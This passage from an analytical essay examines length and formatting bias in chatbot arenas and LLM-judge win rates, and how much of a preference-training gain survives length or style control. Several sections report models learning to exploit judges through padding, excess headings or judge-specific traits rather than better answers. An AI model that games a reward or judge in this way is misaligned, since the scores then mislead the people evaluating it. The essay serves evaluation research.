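Some details fit the idea that voters reward formatting where it helps. Code blocks were associated with winning on coding requests (+13.1%) and losing on writing tasks (−6.1%). Bold was associated with winning for explanations and advice but not for translations. Extra length was associated with a much larger advantage among short answers (+44.6%) than among long ones (+6.3%). This could be because the extra words supplied missing content, or because voters like length but care less about it as answers get longer. The task figures are exploratory,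 since Zilinskas and colleagues sorted the requests by keyword and a third of them fit no category.

Three further checks on whether style control removes bias are less informative than they seem. Models with higher raw ratings format more (a correlation of 0.60), but the ratings come from the same votes that may reward formatting. Bold text matters more among low-rated models (+20.3%) than among high-rated ones (+13.5%), which might mean that weak models rely on it more, but the same votes determine which group a model falls in. Models that format more also lose more points after the adjustment (a correlation of −0.98), but this follows almost automatically from the formula for the adjusted lead, which subtracts the coefficient times the model's average formatting. Zilinskas and colleagues acknowledge these limitations for all three checks.

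### Longer conversations

Compar:IA lets people keep talking to both models before they vote, and formatting mattered less when they did. In the regression with formatting alone, bold text raised the odds of winning by 30.1% after a single exchange and by 7.4% after two or more. With all the features included, the increases were 15.8% and 3.1%. The effect of vocabulary variety fell only slightly, from 16.2% to 13.7%.

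One explanation is that formatting helps people who have little else to judge by. After several exchanges, voters have also seen how each model handles corrections and follow-up questions, so a tidy layout may count for less. Zilinskas and colleagues present this as a hypothesis, citing a meta-analysis of 103 studies with 12,201 participants, which found that visual cues such as headings and emphasis improve learning and reduce mental effort. But those studies tested learning rather than choices between answers, and the meta-analysis found no sign that cues matter less to people who already know more.

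The people who continue also differ from those who vote at once in what they ask and in how good the first answers they got were. Only about 11% of the votes came after a longer conversation. How the regression measures style may also matter, because it counts bold phrases over the whole conversation, and a difference of ten phrases is less noticeable after five exchanges than after one. If voters respond to how different two answers look, the coefficient would shrink even if their taste stayed the same.

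### Do adjusted rankings agree better with benchmarks?

If style control removes bias, the adjusted ranking should agree better with tests of ability that don't depend on votes. Zilinskas and colleagues compared their rankings with seven such benchmarks. (Whether a particular training gain survives tests with known answers is a separate matter.) The table gives rank correlations:

| Benchmark | Models | Raw | Formatting controlled | All features controlled |
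|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 38 | 0.717 | 0.703 | 0.635 |
| GPQA Diamond | 32 | 0.753 | 0.741 | 0.664 |
| FrontierMath | 13 | 0.699 | 0.655 | 0.534 |
| LiveBench | 17 | 0.419 | 0.277 | 0.358 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 10 | 0.537 | 0.488 | 0.303 |
| SciCode | 12 | 0.413 | 0.399 | 0.336 |
| Aider Polyglot | 10 | 0.382 | 0.345 | 0.539 |

Controlling for formatting lowered the correlation on all seven benchmarks. Every 95% confidence interval for the change includes zero, though the one for FrontierMath ends exactly at zero. The seven results are far from independent because many of the same models appear in several of the comparisons, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The data are compatible with style control making the ranking a slightly better, slightly worse or equally good guide to ability.

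Even a clear fall in agreement with benchmarks wouldn't prove that the adjustment had removed quality. Suppose newer models are both more capable and more heavily formatted, and voters' preference for formatting is pure bias. That bias would favor the more capable models, so removing it would lower the agreement. The benchmarks also lean towards mathematics, science and code, so they may miss improvements in everyday advice.

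On Compar:IA's live leaderboard in July 2026, turning on style control moved GPT-5.3 from 47th to 1st and Mistral Medium from 2nd to 28th. Many people would find the new order more believable because of what they already thought of the two models, neither of which was among those matched to the Epoch index. Two of the five models the paper highlights from the live board do have Epoch scores. Gemini 3.1 Pro scores well above Gemini 2.5 Flash on that index, but it ranked ten places below Flash before the adjustment and fifteen places below it afterward.

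Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing the raw and adjusted rankings side by side and stating what the adjustment removes, which may include some completeness. Compar:IA currently shows the adjusted ranking by default. With both rankings, a reader can treat a model's raw and adjusted leads over a rival as the ends of a range, where the raw lead is correct if the style effect is all quality and the adjusted lead is correct if it is all bias. The range holds only if γ is not too small and the two models differ little in unmeasured style.

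### Putting accuracy into the regression

Another approach is to measure substance directly and include it in the regression with style. Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026) did this in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, using 115,396 English-language Arena battles from summer 2024 and April to July 2025. A language model, GLM 5.2, scored each answer's accuracy from 0 to 10. The regression included this accuracy score, 13 style features and a score for each of 105 models.

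Accuracy mattered most. With style held fixed, an answer scoring 7 for accuracy beat one scoring 3 in 73% of cases, although a perfect answer beat one scoring 7 only 57% of the time. An answer one standard deviation longer still won 60% of the time against an equally accurate one. If length had only been a proxy for accuracy, its coefficient should have been close to zero.

This is evidence against the view that voters ignore length, but it doesn't prove that they reward padding. An accurate answer can leave out half of what the person needed, and the longer answer may be more complete. The accuracy scores are also rough. When Fradkin and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 rescore a sample, it and GLM 5.2 put an estimated 81% of answers in the same band (low, middle or high). If GLM 5.2 misses a difference in accuracy, the effect of that difference on votes can be wrongly attributed to length.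 But if GLM 5.2 itself favors long answers, its accuracy scores partly reflect voters' taste for length, and the 60% is too low.

The study also offers some evidence that style is a mediator. Models with higher benchmark scores win more votes, but this advantage shrinks by about half once the regression includes features of the answers. Fradkin and colleagues take this to suggest that capable models earn part of their lead by giving more accurate and better formatted answers.

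### Is a taste for formatting part of quality?

Even if a trial proved that voters like bold headings for their own sake, some people would object to calling this a bias. A person who asks for a comparison of three phones and prefers a table to four paragraphs has made no mistake, because they have to read the answer and they know what they find easy to read. A ranking presented as a measure of preference should arguably count that preference.

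But that argument supports counting each person's taste, and tastes differ. Fradkin and colleagues estimate that a table helps an answer with the average user, yet 42% of users prefer the version without one. They also estimate that about 46% dislike emoji and 9% prefer shorter answers. They infer these shares from the spread of the votes and treat each battle as independent, so some of the variation may come from the same person's preferences changing from day to day. Caoui (2025), in *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs*, also finds that people's tastes differ mainly over style, while perceived quality follows benchmark performance fairly closely. A ranking that rewards tables based on average preferences therefore serves the majority but gives everyone else a worse recommendation.

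*Personalized Benchmarking* (Gârbacea, Wang and Tan, 2026) compares the overall ranking with a separate ranking for each of 115 Chatbot Arena users with at least 25 votes. The average correlation was 0.04 with the Bradley-Terry model and 0.43 with Elo ratings, which update after every vote. The paper concludes that overall rankings fail most users. However, users had submitted an average of 59 different prompts and had about 20 models to rank, so a typical model appeared only about six times per user. Rankings from so few votes are mostly noise, which by itself pushes the correlation toward zero. Both methods used the same votes, so the gap between their correlations also suggests that much of the result depends on the method.

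The opposing view accepts that these tastes are legitimate but denies that satisfying them is a form of capability. For example, Fradkin and colleagues described a user's preferences in Gemini 2.5 Pro's prompt, and estimate that the resulting answer beats the model's ordinary answer 68% of the time. The model's weights, and so the knowledge stored in them, did not change. A taste for links accounts for 42% of the benefit of these instructions. The researchers also simulated a service that picks the best of ten models' answers for each user and prompt. Its answers beat Gemini 2.5 Pro's 65% of the time, even though the models it chooses average 63 on a benchmark index where Gemini scores 70. Both win rates were calculated from the fitted preferences, without new human votes.

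Research on preference models also suggests that predicting what people like is partly a different skill from recognizing a correct answer. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained preference models on up to 15 million pairs of forum posts. Larger models were better at spotting flawed answers and more neutral about style, but no better at predicting subjective preferences. The researchers suspect that some of the tests of subjective preference reward style.

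The style-adjusted ranking is more useful for deciding whether a reported gain is real. A user who wants tables can ask for them, but asking a model to be correct helps much less. A gain that an instruction could have produced is still useful in a product, but it is weak evidence that training improved the model. Someone choosing a chatbot for people who will never change the default settings has more reason to use the raw ranking.

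### The missing trial

LMSYS said in August 2024 that it looked forward to running randomized trials of length and markdown. In September 2026, Zilinskas and colleagues were still calling for such a trial. The test by Bharadwaj and colleagues comes closest, but it covered a few hundred rewritten answers and used paid annotators instead of an arena's own voters.

The trial would be easy to run for formatting, because a program can remove headers, bold and bullets without changing any words, so no language model has to rewrite the answer. An arena could strip the markdown from one randomly chosen answer in a small share of its battles. If this lowered the answer's win rate by about as much as the regression predicts, the coefficient would reflect a response to presentation. A much smaller drop would mean that the regression has been penalizing heavily formatted answers for something else, perhaps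 for being better. Detecting a shift from 50% to 52.6%, the size of the bold association in the full French regression, would take around 2,900 votes, or about two weeks of Compar:IA's average traffic.

Length is harder to test on its own because no program can add or remove words without changing the content. In the best available test, people would check that the longer and shorter answers contain the same facts. The test would also examine several kinds of extra text separately, since repetition, background and worked steps are likely to have different effects.

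A trial of this kind would measure how much presentation sways votes, but not whether voters are right to be swayed. To test that, the arena could ask some readers a question about what they had just read. If people found the answer faster or remembered it better with the headings in place, the headings were useful. If they only felt more confident, as they did with the longer explanations, the adjustment is removing bias.

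## Working out how much of a training gain is length

Someone judging a new training method usually cares less about a model's rank than about what the training changed. The best way to see this is to compare the model just before and just after the training. Both versions have the same size, pretraining data and earlier tuning, so none of those can explain a difference in score. Response length still can, because the training may have changed it.

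### Scoring both checkpoints

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model at some point in its training. The "before" checkpoint should be the one that the preference training started from. Using the raw pretrained model would credit the new method with every earlier stage of tuning as well. Both checkpoints answer the same prompts with the same settings, and the same judge compares them with the same baseline. A paper should then report the average length, the raw score and the adjusted score for each. The share of the gain that survives the adjustment is

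$$S = \frac{A_{\text{after}} - A_{\text{before}}}{R_{\text{after}} - R_{\text{before}}}$$

where *R* is the raw score and *A* the adjusted one.

*Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) gives enough figures to work this out for OpenChat 3.5, a chat model with 7 billion parameters. Before DPO training, the model wrote much shorter answers than the baseline, and its AlpacaEval win rate was 12.4% raw and 17.7% length-controlled. After one round of training, the rates were 30.4% and 29.6%. The raw gain is therefore 18.0 points and the length-controlled gain 11.9, so *S* is 66%. About a third of the raw gain disappears when length is controlled for, which the final scores alone would not show because they differ by less than a point.

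The share is unreliable when the raw gain is small, because dividing by a small number lets slight noise in that number change the result a lot. The share can also be negative, as it would be for the Llama 3 8B method that beat DPO only after the length adjustment. The raw and length-adjusted gains should therefore appear next to the share.

### Three rounds instead of one

In iterated DPO, the model writes new answers after each round, a reward model picks the better answer in each pair, and the next round trains on those choices. The reward model that Liu and colleagues used had learned from GPT-4's rankings, so this is AI-feedback training. They ran three rounds, once without any control on length and once with a penalty on longer answers from the second round on:

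| OpenChat 3.5 | Length (characters) | Raw win rate | Length-controlled | Surviving share | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1,376 | 12.4 | 17.7 | – | 13.0 |
| One round | about 2,060 | 30.4 | 29.6 | 66% | 22.1 |
| Three rounds | about 5,600 | 57.6 | 45.5 | 62% | 18.1 |
| Three rounds, length penalty | 2,045 | 50.3 | 50.5 | 87% | 20.7 |

Before training, the raw score was 5.3 points below the adjusted one. After training without the penalty, it was 12.1 points above, so the raw score rose 17.4 points more than the adjusted one. (The paper's text gives 12% as the length-controlled score rather than the gap, which looks like a mistake, since its table lists that score as 45.5%.)

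The surviving share fell only slightly, from 66% after one round to 62% after three, but the Arena-Hard results cast doubt on the later figure. The second and third rounds added 15.9 points to the length-controlled win rate and lowered the Arena-Hard score by 4 points. The two benchmarks use different questions, so their results needn't agree. Still, AlpacaEval's regression can miss part of the length effect when answers are this much longer than the baseline's, so some of those 15.9 points probably come from length.

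One of the verbose answers printed in the paper is about why the moon is visible during the day. It has numbered points with bold headings, and the first claims that a full moon is almost as bright as the sun, when the sun is roughly 400,000 times brighter.

The run with the penalty is a useful comparison because it used the same starting model, prompts and reward model. Dropping the penalty raised the raw win rate by 7.3 points but lowered the adjusted win rate by 5.0. A developer choosing between the two runs by raw win rate would have picked the one with answers almost three times as long.

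Part of the growth in length seems to come from training a model on its own answers. In *AIPO*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained Mistral 7B with DPO on other models' answers, then on its own, keeping the prompts and the ranking model the same. The switch raised the average length from 1,623 to 2,198 characters and the raw win rate from 16.4% to 25.2%. The length-controlled win rate rose only from 20.8% to 23.7%, about a third of the raw gain. They also found that repeating the process over several rounds made the lengthening worse.

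Shen and colleagues point out that two answers from the same model are very alike and so hard to rank, and they suspect that DPO then responds too strongly to small differences. Soumik's test pairs suggest another reason, which is that a mild preference for length matters most when two answers are nearly equal, as a model's own answers to one prompt often are.

### Matching lengths instead of adjusting for them

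AdapAlpaca, which Hu and colleagues built on AlpacaEval's 805 instructions, controls for length without a regression. GPT-4 Turbo answers each instruction once in each of five length ranges, from 0–200 words to 800–1,000. The judge then compares the tested model's answer with the GPT-4 Turbo answer from the same range. For example, it compares a 250-word answer with the GPT-4 Turbo answer of 200–400 words.

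The length-controlled win rate estimates how often the model would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's, while this length-matched comparison tests how good the model's answers are at their actual length.

Hu and colleagues applied both the ordinary AlpacaEval comparison and the length-matched one to TÜLU 2, a family of open models, before and after DPO. The last two columns here are calculated from their win rates:

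| Size | Length (words) | Raw win rate | Length-matched win rate | Share in points | Share in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 204 → 283 | 3.60 → 8.33 (+4.73) | 5.84 → 9.04 (+3.20) | 68% | 53% |
| 13B | 193 → 277 | 4.35 → 10.82 (+6.47) | 8.07 → 13.17 (+5.10) | 79% | 56% |
| 70B | 184 → 267 | 7.34 → 15.67 (+8.33) | 10.94 → 17.90 (+6.96) | 84% | 67% |

DPO made the answers 39–45% longer. At every model size, most of the gain in percentage points remained on the length-matched test. All the models score higher on that test because it removes the length advantage of GPT-4's usual answers, which average 363 words.

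The shares are lower in log-odds, the scale that the Bradley-Terry model and AlpacaEval's regression use. Even a large improvement in strength moves a win rate near 0% by only a few points. The length-matched scores start higher, where the same improvement adds more points, so the share looks larger when measured in points. At 7B, DPO multiplied the odds of winning by 2.4 on the raw comparison and by 1.6 on the length-matched one. I find the log-odds figures more informative for models that lose nine times in ten. The choice of scale matters much less for win rates between about 30% and 70%.

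The apparent trend with size isn't reliable either. With 805 instructions, each of these win rates has a standard error of about one point, which is enough to reverse the order of 79% and 84%.

Length matching also changes the opponent. The 7B model's average answer grew from about 200 words to over 280, so after training many of its answers faced GPT-4 answers from a longer range. The share is too low if GPT-4 writes better with more room, since the trained model then faced a harder test, but too high if GPT-4 padded its answers to reach the required length. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that fitting an answer to a set length can change its quality. The ranges are also wide, so a 210-word answer can still be compared with a 390-word one.

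Length-controlled win rates and length-matched comparisons can disagree about whether a gain is entirely due to length. Hu and colleagues gave GPT-4 Turbo a prompt that asked for detailed, relevant and logical answers, and its raw win rate against its own ordinary answers rose from 50% to 70.2%. The length-controlled win rate was 49.4%, so by that measure the whole gain was length. In the length-matched comparison, the prompted answers won 57.8% of the time, and human annotators who saw the matched pairs preferred them 58.9% of the time.

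Hu and colleagues count it against the regression that annotators who saw the *unmatched* pairs chose the enhanced answers 66.7% of the time, far from 49.4%. That isn't quite fair, because those people were comparing long answers with shorter ones, and the regression is meant to remove whatever length contributed to their choice. The matched pairs are better evidence. They suggest that the prompt did improve the answers somewhat and that the regression removed the improvement along with the length. (Ordinary GPT-4 answers might not score exactly 50% against the length-matched ones, so the size of that improvement is uncertain.)

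### A reward for nothing but length

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, tested what a rise in win rate proves by taking quality out of the reward altogether. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models with reinforcement learning on three kinds of task: general questions (WebGPT), technical questions from Stack Exchange (Stack) and assistant dialogues (RLCD). In the normal version, the model maximized the score of a learned reward model. In the other version, it maximized

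$$R(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\text{len}(y)}{L} - 1\right|$$

which is highest when answer *y* has the target length *L* and ignores what the answer says. As a further check, they sampled eight answers from the untrained model and submitted the longest. Judges built on OpenAI models compared each version with the model before this training, so 50% means no improvement:

| Task | Length before (tokens) | Learned reward | Length-only reward | Longest of eight |
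|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 | 58% (230 tokens) | 56% (118) | 48% (141) |
| Stack | 203 | 58% (257) | 59% (252) | 57% (249) |
| RLCD | 59 | 63% (94) | 64% (98) | 52% (117) |

The length-only reward had no information about quality, yet it did about as well as the learned one on all three tasks. A win rate of 58% or 63% was therefore no evidence that the reward model had taught anything about quality.

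The last column suggests that length alone doesn't explain all of the gains. On WebGPT, the longest of eight answers averaged 141 tokens and lost slightly more often than it won, while the model trained for length averaged only 118 tokens and won 56% of the time. On Stack, choosing the longest answer worked nearly as well as training, so length may well explain most of the gain. On the other two tasks, training for length must have changed something else that the judges liked. Singhal and colleagues suspect that this was due to the penalty for drifting from the starting model. The penalty discourages repetition and gibberish, so the model may have had to become more descriptive to reach the target length. When they removed it, the RLCD answers grew to 163 tokens and the win rate fell to 51%.

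They also computed how much of the gain in the reward itself remained after accounting for length. They sorted answers into bands 20 tokens wide and measured how much the learned reward rose within each band, which leaves out any rise from moving into a longer band. Only 2% of the gain remained on WebGPT, 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack. The 2% figure is uncertain because the answers had more than doubled in length, so few bands contained many answers from both before and after training. A run with a stronger penalty for drifting from the starting model, whose answers averaged 120 tokens, gave 15%.

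These are small models from 2023, and their reward models were weak. On WebGPT, the reward model matched the human preference only 61.5% of the time. With better reward models, length may account for less of the gain, though the newer results below suggest that it still accounts for some.

### When raw and adjusted scores coincide

In self-rewarding training, a model judges its own answers and then trains on its verdicts. Meta-rewarding adds a step in which the model also judges those verdicts. Both look almost free of length effects in a table by Shen and colleagues, where the starting model is Llama 3 8B:

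| Method | Length (characters) | Raw win rate | Length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rewarding | 1,967 | 34.6 | 34.9 |
| Meta-rewarding | 2,003 | 39.5 | 39.4 |

The scores match because these answers are about as long as the baseline's, so the regression removes little. If these models wrote shorter answers before training, length could still account for part of their gain, as it did for OpenChat after one round. Checking this would require the starting model's answer length and both of its scores.

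Length explains less of the gap between the two methods. Meta-rewarding's answers are only 36 characters longer, and it leads by 4.9 points before adjusting for length and 4.5 points after, so about 92% of its lead remains.

The lengths also matched partly by design. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) reports that turning off the method's length control lengthened the answers and raised the raw win rate but lowered the length-controlled win rate. OpenChat showed the same pattern without its length penalty.

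### Reinforcement learning with newer judges

Chang, Lo and colleagues (2026), in *How2Everything*, trained models to write step-by-step instructions for everyday and technical tasks. Their judge, an 8-billion-parameter model trained to imitate GPT-5's verdicts, looks for any failure that would stop the reader from reaching the goal. The score is the percentage of procedures without one, so there is no baseline model. The same judge supplied the reward during training. In the main runs the models also earned a reward for staying close to the length of a reference answer, and preliminary runs left it out:

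| Model | Before | With length reward | Without length reward | Share of gain with length held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 30.3 | 43.5 (1.01 × reference length) | 54.4 (1.34 ×) | 55% |
| Qwen3-8B | 38.5 | 48.6 (1.00 ×) | 67.0 (1.53 ×) | 35% |

Without the length reward, the 8B model gained 28.5 points, but nearly two-thirds of that gain disappeared when its answers had to stay at the reference length.

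A separate analysis in the paper helps explain the extra points. Across seven models without this training, each extra percentage point of length relative to the reference was associated with 1.5% higher odds of passing. Starting from the scores with the length reward, that rate predicts about 56% for the 4B model at 1.34 times the reference length and 68% for the 8B model at 1.53 times. The actual scores were 54.4% and 67.0%, so the models that were free to write more scored about what this judge generally gives answers of that length.

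It is harder to tell whether the longer procedures were better. Chang and colleagues found early on that wordier rewrites could score higher even when they were meant to add no information, which suggests that the judge rewarded padding. But they also list missing times, quantities and temperatures among the common failures, and an answer that includes these has to be longer. The models had to write a fixed number of steps, so they could only use extra words to make each step more explicit. Some of that added detail is probably useful to someone following the procedure.

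Training with a current frontier model as the judge can also lengthen answers. In *RLAR*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models on a mixture of mathematics, code, translation and chat, with GPT-5's scores as the only reward. They describe the resulting answers as 30% longer than those of models trained partly on rule-based rewards. Compared with the same models before training, which is the more relevant comparison here, their measure of average length rose from 153 to 203 for Llama 3.1 8B (33%) and from 1,064 to 1,462 for Qwen3 8B (37%). GPT-5 also scored the chat answers, and those scores rose by 2.4 and 6.6 points out of 100, respectively. The paper gives no length-adjusted scores, so it is unknown how much of these gains would remain after adjusting for length. The length averages also include mathematics and code, where longer working may be necessary.

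Adjusted results on Arena-Hard are more reassuring. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) compares several reinforcement-learning runs and finds that style control lowers the win rates of those trained on open-ended prompts by 2.4 to 2.9 points without changing their order. These models' answers hadn't grown much, at least on AlpacaEval, where training only on chat prompts lengthened them from 668 to 729 tokens. But the starting model has no style-controlled score, because its answers lack data that the official code needs, so the share of the gain that remains after style control can't be calculated.

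The answer can also depend heavily on how one takes the length away. Weng, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude*, trained Qwen3-4B on a learned reward for quality alone, then with three different ways of encouraging brevity. They tuned all three to cut the output by about a third, and GPT-4.1 judged the results on Arena-Hard's second version:

| Qwen3-4B | Average tokens | Hard prompts | Share of gain kept | Creative writing | Share of gain kept |
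|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3,792 | 15.6 | – | 16.5 | – |
| Quality reward only | 4,207 | 21.0 | 100% | 48.2 | 100% |
| With QGLAS | 2,845 | 20.4 | 88% | 50.5 | 107% |
| With GRLC | 2,877 | 20.1 | 83% | 42.5 | 82% |
| With GR³ | 2,824 | 17.1 | 27% | 45.5 | 91% |

On the hard prompts, one method kept 88% of the gain and GR³ kept 27%, with almost the same number of tokens. GR³ probably interfered with learning. Weng and colleagues show that it sometimes reverses the training signal, so the model learns to avoid an answer that the quality reward favored. Anyone who had run only GR³ might have concluded instead that most of the gain was length.

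The creative-writing gain is large and barely depends on the total token count. However, that count includes the model's hidden reasoning as well as the answer the judge reads. Some of the reduction may have come from shorter reasoning, so the visible answers may have shrunk by much less than a third.

### Why the surviving share is not a bound

If 60% of a gain survives a length adjustment, the real improvement could be more or less than 60% of the gain. Suppose a model gains 10 points, of which 3 come from working through problems step by step, 3 from padding and 4 from sounding more confident. Only the worked steps are a real improvement, so 30% of the gain is real. The worked steps and the padding both add length, so a length adjustment removes both and keeps the 4 points for confidence. The surviving share is 40%, and none of it is real improvement. If the worked steps had been worth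 6 points, the padding 1 and the confidence 3, the surviving share would have been 30% and the real improvement 60%.

Training can change other features of style as much as length. In a deliberately simple experiment, *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* trained Llama 3.2 3B with DPO on pairs in which the preferred answer had three bold section headings and the rejected one had two. The model's average rose from 5.9 headings to 81.1, with nearly every word turned into a heading. DPO had moved the model in the direction of the preference, towards more headings, but far past the number in any training answer. When the model was trained only to imitate the preferred answers, its average fell to 4.4, closer to their three. With the DPO preferences reversed, the average fell to 1.1, and with three headings in both answers it hardly changed.

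Anyone would notice 81 headings, but a similar push towards flattery or false confidence would be harder to spot, and adjusting for length would leave most of its effect in the score. It is therefore worth comparing the preferred and rejected answers in the training data on any feature a judge might like, even when the average difference is small.

Very high scores can also survive a broader adjustment. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B against judges that reason before they decide. With style control on, the best version scored 90.8% on Arena-Hard's creative-writing prompts and 86.2% on its hard prompts, placing second in both tables. A small model from 2024 is unlikely to have become that good at difficult software and mathematics questions. It probably learned to produce something that the judge rewards and that counting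 tokens and markdown doesn't capture.

After controlling for length, changing the judge can show whether some of the remaining gain is specific to one judge. When Chang and colleagues held length at the reference, the 4B model gained 13.2 points according to the judge it had trained on, but 9.2 according to both GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Up to 4 points of the length-controlled gain may therefore have been specific to the training judge, although the three judges' scales aren't strictly comparable.

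Controlling for length can also understate a gain, because length can be a mediator: useful content, such as worked steps or the cooking temperatures in a recipe, makes an answer both better and longer. The gain from the GPT-4 prompt, for example, disappeared in the regression but remained when human annotators judged the answers.

A low share is still a good reason to read a sample of the answers that got longer and see what the extra words add. A high share makes length an unlikely explanation for the gain, but someone still has to check whether the answers improved, because models trained on rubrics can score higher while answering worse.

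## Checking the gain against tests with known answers

A length-controlled or style-controlled score is still based on preferences, so a gain that remains after the adjustment may come from an aspect of style that nobody measured. Of the checks so far, only a test with known answers directly measures whether substance improved. It compares the model's output with an answer key, or uses a program to check the output against a rule, so polish doesn't raise the score. If the question is how many tablespoons a US cup holds, a bare "16" and a padded answer with bullets that gives the same number get the same mark.

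Having a judge model mark answers right or wrong is a poor substitute for a test with known answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared judges' marks with the true answers on HELM, a large collection of benchmarks. Each judge overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because models often make the same mistakes and a judge that shares a mistake marks it as correct. The overstatement was largest for models from the judge's own family. A developer risks this error by training a small model on a large model's preferences and then having the large model grade its accuracy. The paper recommends calibrating every pairing of model and judge against true answers.

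### What DPO did to knowledge, instruction following and safety

Feuer and colleagues' altered-answer experiments suggested that a judge penalized tone more than factual errors. They also built SOS-Bench (Substance Outweighs Style) to test how training on such preferences affects substance. It combines 19 existing benchmarks, for a total of 152,380 test items, all with known answers. Of these, 129,090 test safety, 22,550 test world knowledge (which here includes mathematics, coding and reasoning), and only 740 test instruction following.

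The researchers took Llama 3 8B models fine-tuned on three different collections of example conversations and trained each one further with DPO. The preference data was always UltraFeedback, which, according to *Length-Controlled Margin-Based Preference Optimization without Reference Model* (2025), contains feedback from language models. This was therefore AI-feedback training. The judge scores below are unadjusted win rates on Arena-Hard-Auto:

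| Starting data | Judge score | World knowledge | Instruction following | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu-SFT-Mix | 4.3 → 12.4 (+8.1) | 25.5 → 24.5 (−1.0) | 43.8 → 44.5 (+0.7) | 50.6 → 51.0 (+0.4) |
| Magpie | 18.0 → 40.8 (+22.8) | 23.6 → 21.8 (−1.8) | 36.6 → 38.5 (+1.9) | 43.9 → 48.9 (+5.0) |
| UltraChat | 9.2 → 13.8 (+4.6) | 23.2 → 21.4 (−1.8) | 41.4 → 39.4 (−2.0) | 47.9 → 48.5 (+0.6) |

Each time, the judge score rose and the knowledge score fell. Each knowledge score has a margin of error of 0.5 points, so the drops are probably not due to chance. The instruction-following scores have margins of about 3.5 points, and none of the three changes in them is distinguishable from zero.

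Magpie's safety gain is far larger than its margin of 0.3 points, so it counts as a real improvement on this measure. One of the safety benchmarks, WMDP, tests dangerous knowledge and rewards wrong answers, so a model can gain on it by forgetting things. But WMDP supplies less than 3% of the safety items, too few to explain the five-point gain. The Magpie model started with the lowest safety score, and after DPO it still scored lower than the Tulu model had before DPO.

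The UltraChat row is less certain because another table in the paper gives different figures for what should be the same models. In that table, the judge score starts at 4.4 instead of 9.2, which doubles the gain, and safety ends at 46.8, a loss of 1.1 points. Knowledge falls by the same amount in both tables.

### How much the comparison proves

The 22.8-point gain in judge score and the 1.8-point loss in knowledge are in different units, so the direction of each change is informative but the ratio between them isn't. The comparison therefore doesn't show that the whole gain was style. Suppose a model's answers go from slightly worse than the baseline's to slightly better on every question. Its win rate could rise from 0% to 100% while its accuracy stayed the same, because a clearer explanation of a correct answer still counts as one correct answer.

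The tests also leave out requests without an answer key, such as the letter to a landlord. If DPO made the Magpie model better at these, the judge may have rewarded a real improvement that SOS-Bench doesn't measure. Exact-match scoring can also mark a correct answer wrong when a model that has become wordier surrounds it with other text or puts it in an unexpected format, so some of the apparent loss of knowledge could be a change in how the model presents its answers.

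A comparison between rows of the table is stronger evidence. Before DPO, the Magpie model had four times the judge score of the Tulu model, yet it scored lower on all three groups of tests (knowledge, instruction following and safety). After DPO, it led by 40.8 to 12.4 on judge score and was still lower on all three. The tests are sensitive enough to detect better training. When Feuer and colleagues fine-tuned models on larger sets of example conversations, scores improved on all three groups of tests, and only the judge score didn't follow this pattern.

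They also tried other preference-training methods on the UltraChat model:

| Method | Judge score | World knowledge | Instruction following | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.4 | 23.2 | 41.4 | 47.9 |
| KTO | 10.6 | 22.1 | 42.4 | 47.4 |
| ORPO | 11.5 | 23.6 | 42.9 | 43.1 |
| RDPO | 13.6 | 21.7 | 39.6 | 47.4 |
| DPO | 13.8 | 21.4 | 39.4 | 46.8 |
| IPO | 15.7 | 21.3 | 38.6 | 48.5 |

IPO had the highest judge score and the lowest scores on knowledge and instruction following, though it was the safest. ORPO did best on knowledge and instruction following, but its safety score fell by almost five points. Many of these differences are small, but nothing in the table suggests that the method with the best judge score also has the best substance.

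These results come from 8-billion-parameter models and one preference dataset. Feuer and colleagues note that earlier work on RLHF had found similar losses of knowledge only in small models, and they did not test larger ones. The results show that AI-feedback training *can* raise a judge's score while the model's knowledge falls, but not how much to subtract from a frontier model's win rate.

Length control doesn't remove the problem. *Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation* (2025) compared DPO with its own method, MMPO, using length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval. One DPO setting had the highest win rate, but its average on LM Harness, a suite of standard tests, was 1.5% lower than MMPO's. This is limited evidence, because the paper is promoting MMPO and compares two trained models rather than one model before and after training. Its reporting is still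 worth copying. It gives the win rate at the point in training where accuracy peaked and the accuracy where the win rate peaked, so a reader can see how much is lost on one measure by choosing the best point on the other.

### Do the two kinds of benchmark agree?

Feuer and colleagues also compared eight leading models of 2024 across four leaderboards. HELM and LiveBench, which both use known answers, had a correlation of 0.94 with each other. They agreed less with leaderboards based on preferences:

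| | Chatbot Arena (voters) | Arena-Hard-Auto (judge) |
|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 0.65 | 0.51 |
| HELM | 0.68 | 0.40 |

These figures do not support the claim in the paper's abstract that judges' preferences "do not correlate" with concrete measures of safety, knowledge and instruction following. With only eight models, a correlation of 0.40 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.9. The French votes on Compar:IA correlated with capability benchmarks to a similar degree, so moderate agreement seems the safest description.

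Even a high correlation across models wouldn't validate a particular training gain, since DPO raised the judge score and lowered the knowledge score for all three starting datasets.

### Training on checklists

A natural response is to give the judge less freedom. In rubric training, each prompt comes with a checklist of criteria, such as "lists at least three symptoms", and a judge decides which ones an answer meets. The reward is usually the weighted share of criteria met:

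$$R(y) = \frac{\sum_i w_i\, s_i(y)}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Here *s* is 1 if the judge marks answer *y* as meeting criterion *i* and 0 if not, and *w* is the criterion's weight. Two studies from 2026 found that this kind of reward can make answers worse, even though it looks much safer than asking which of two answers is better because each point has a stated reason.

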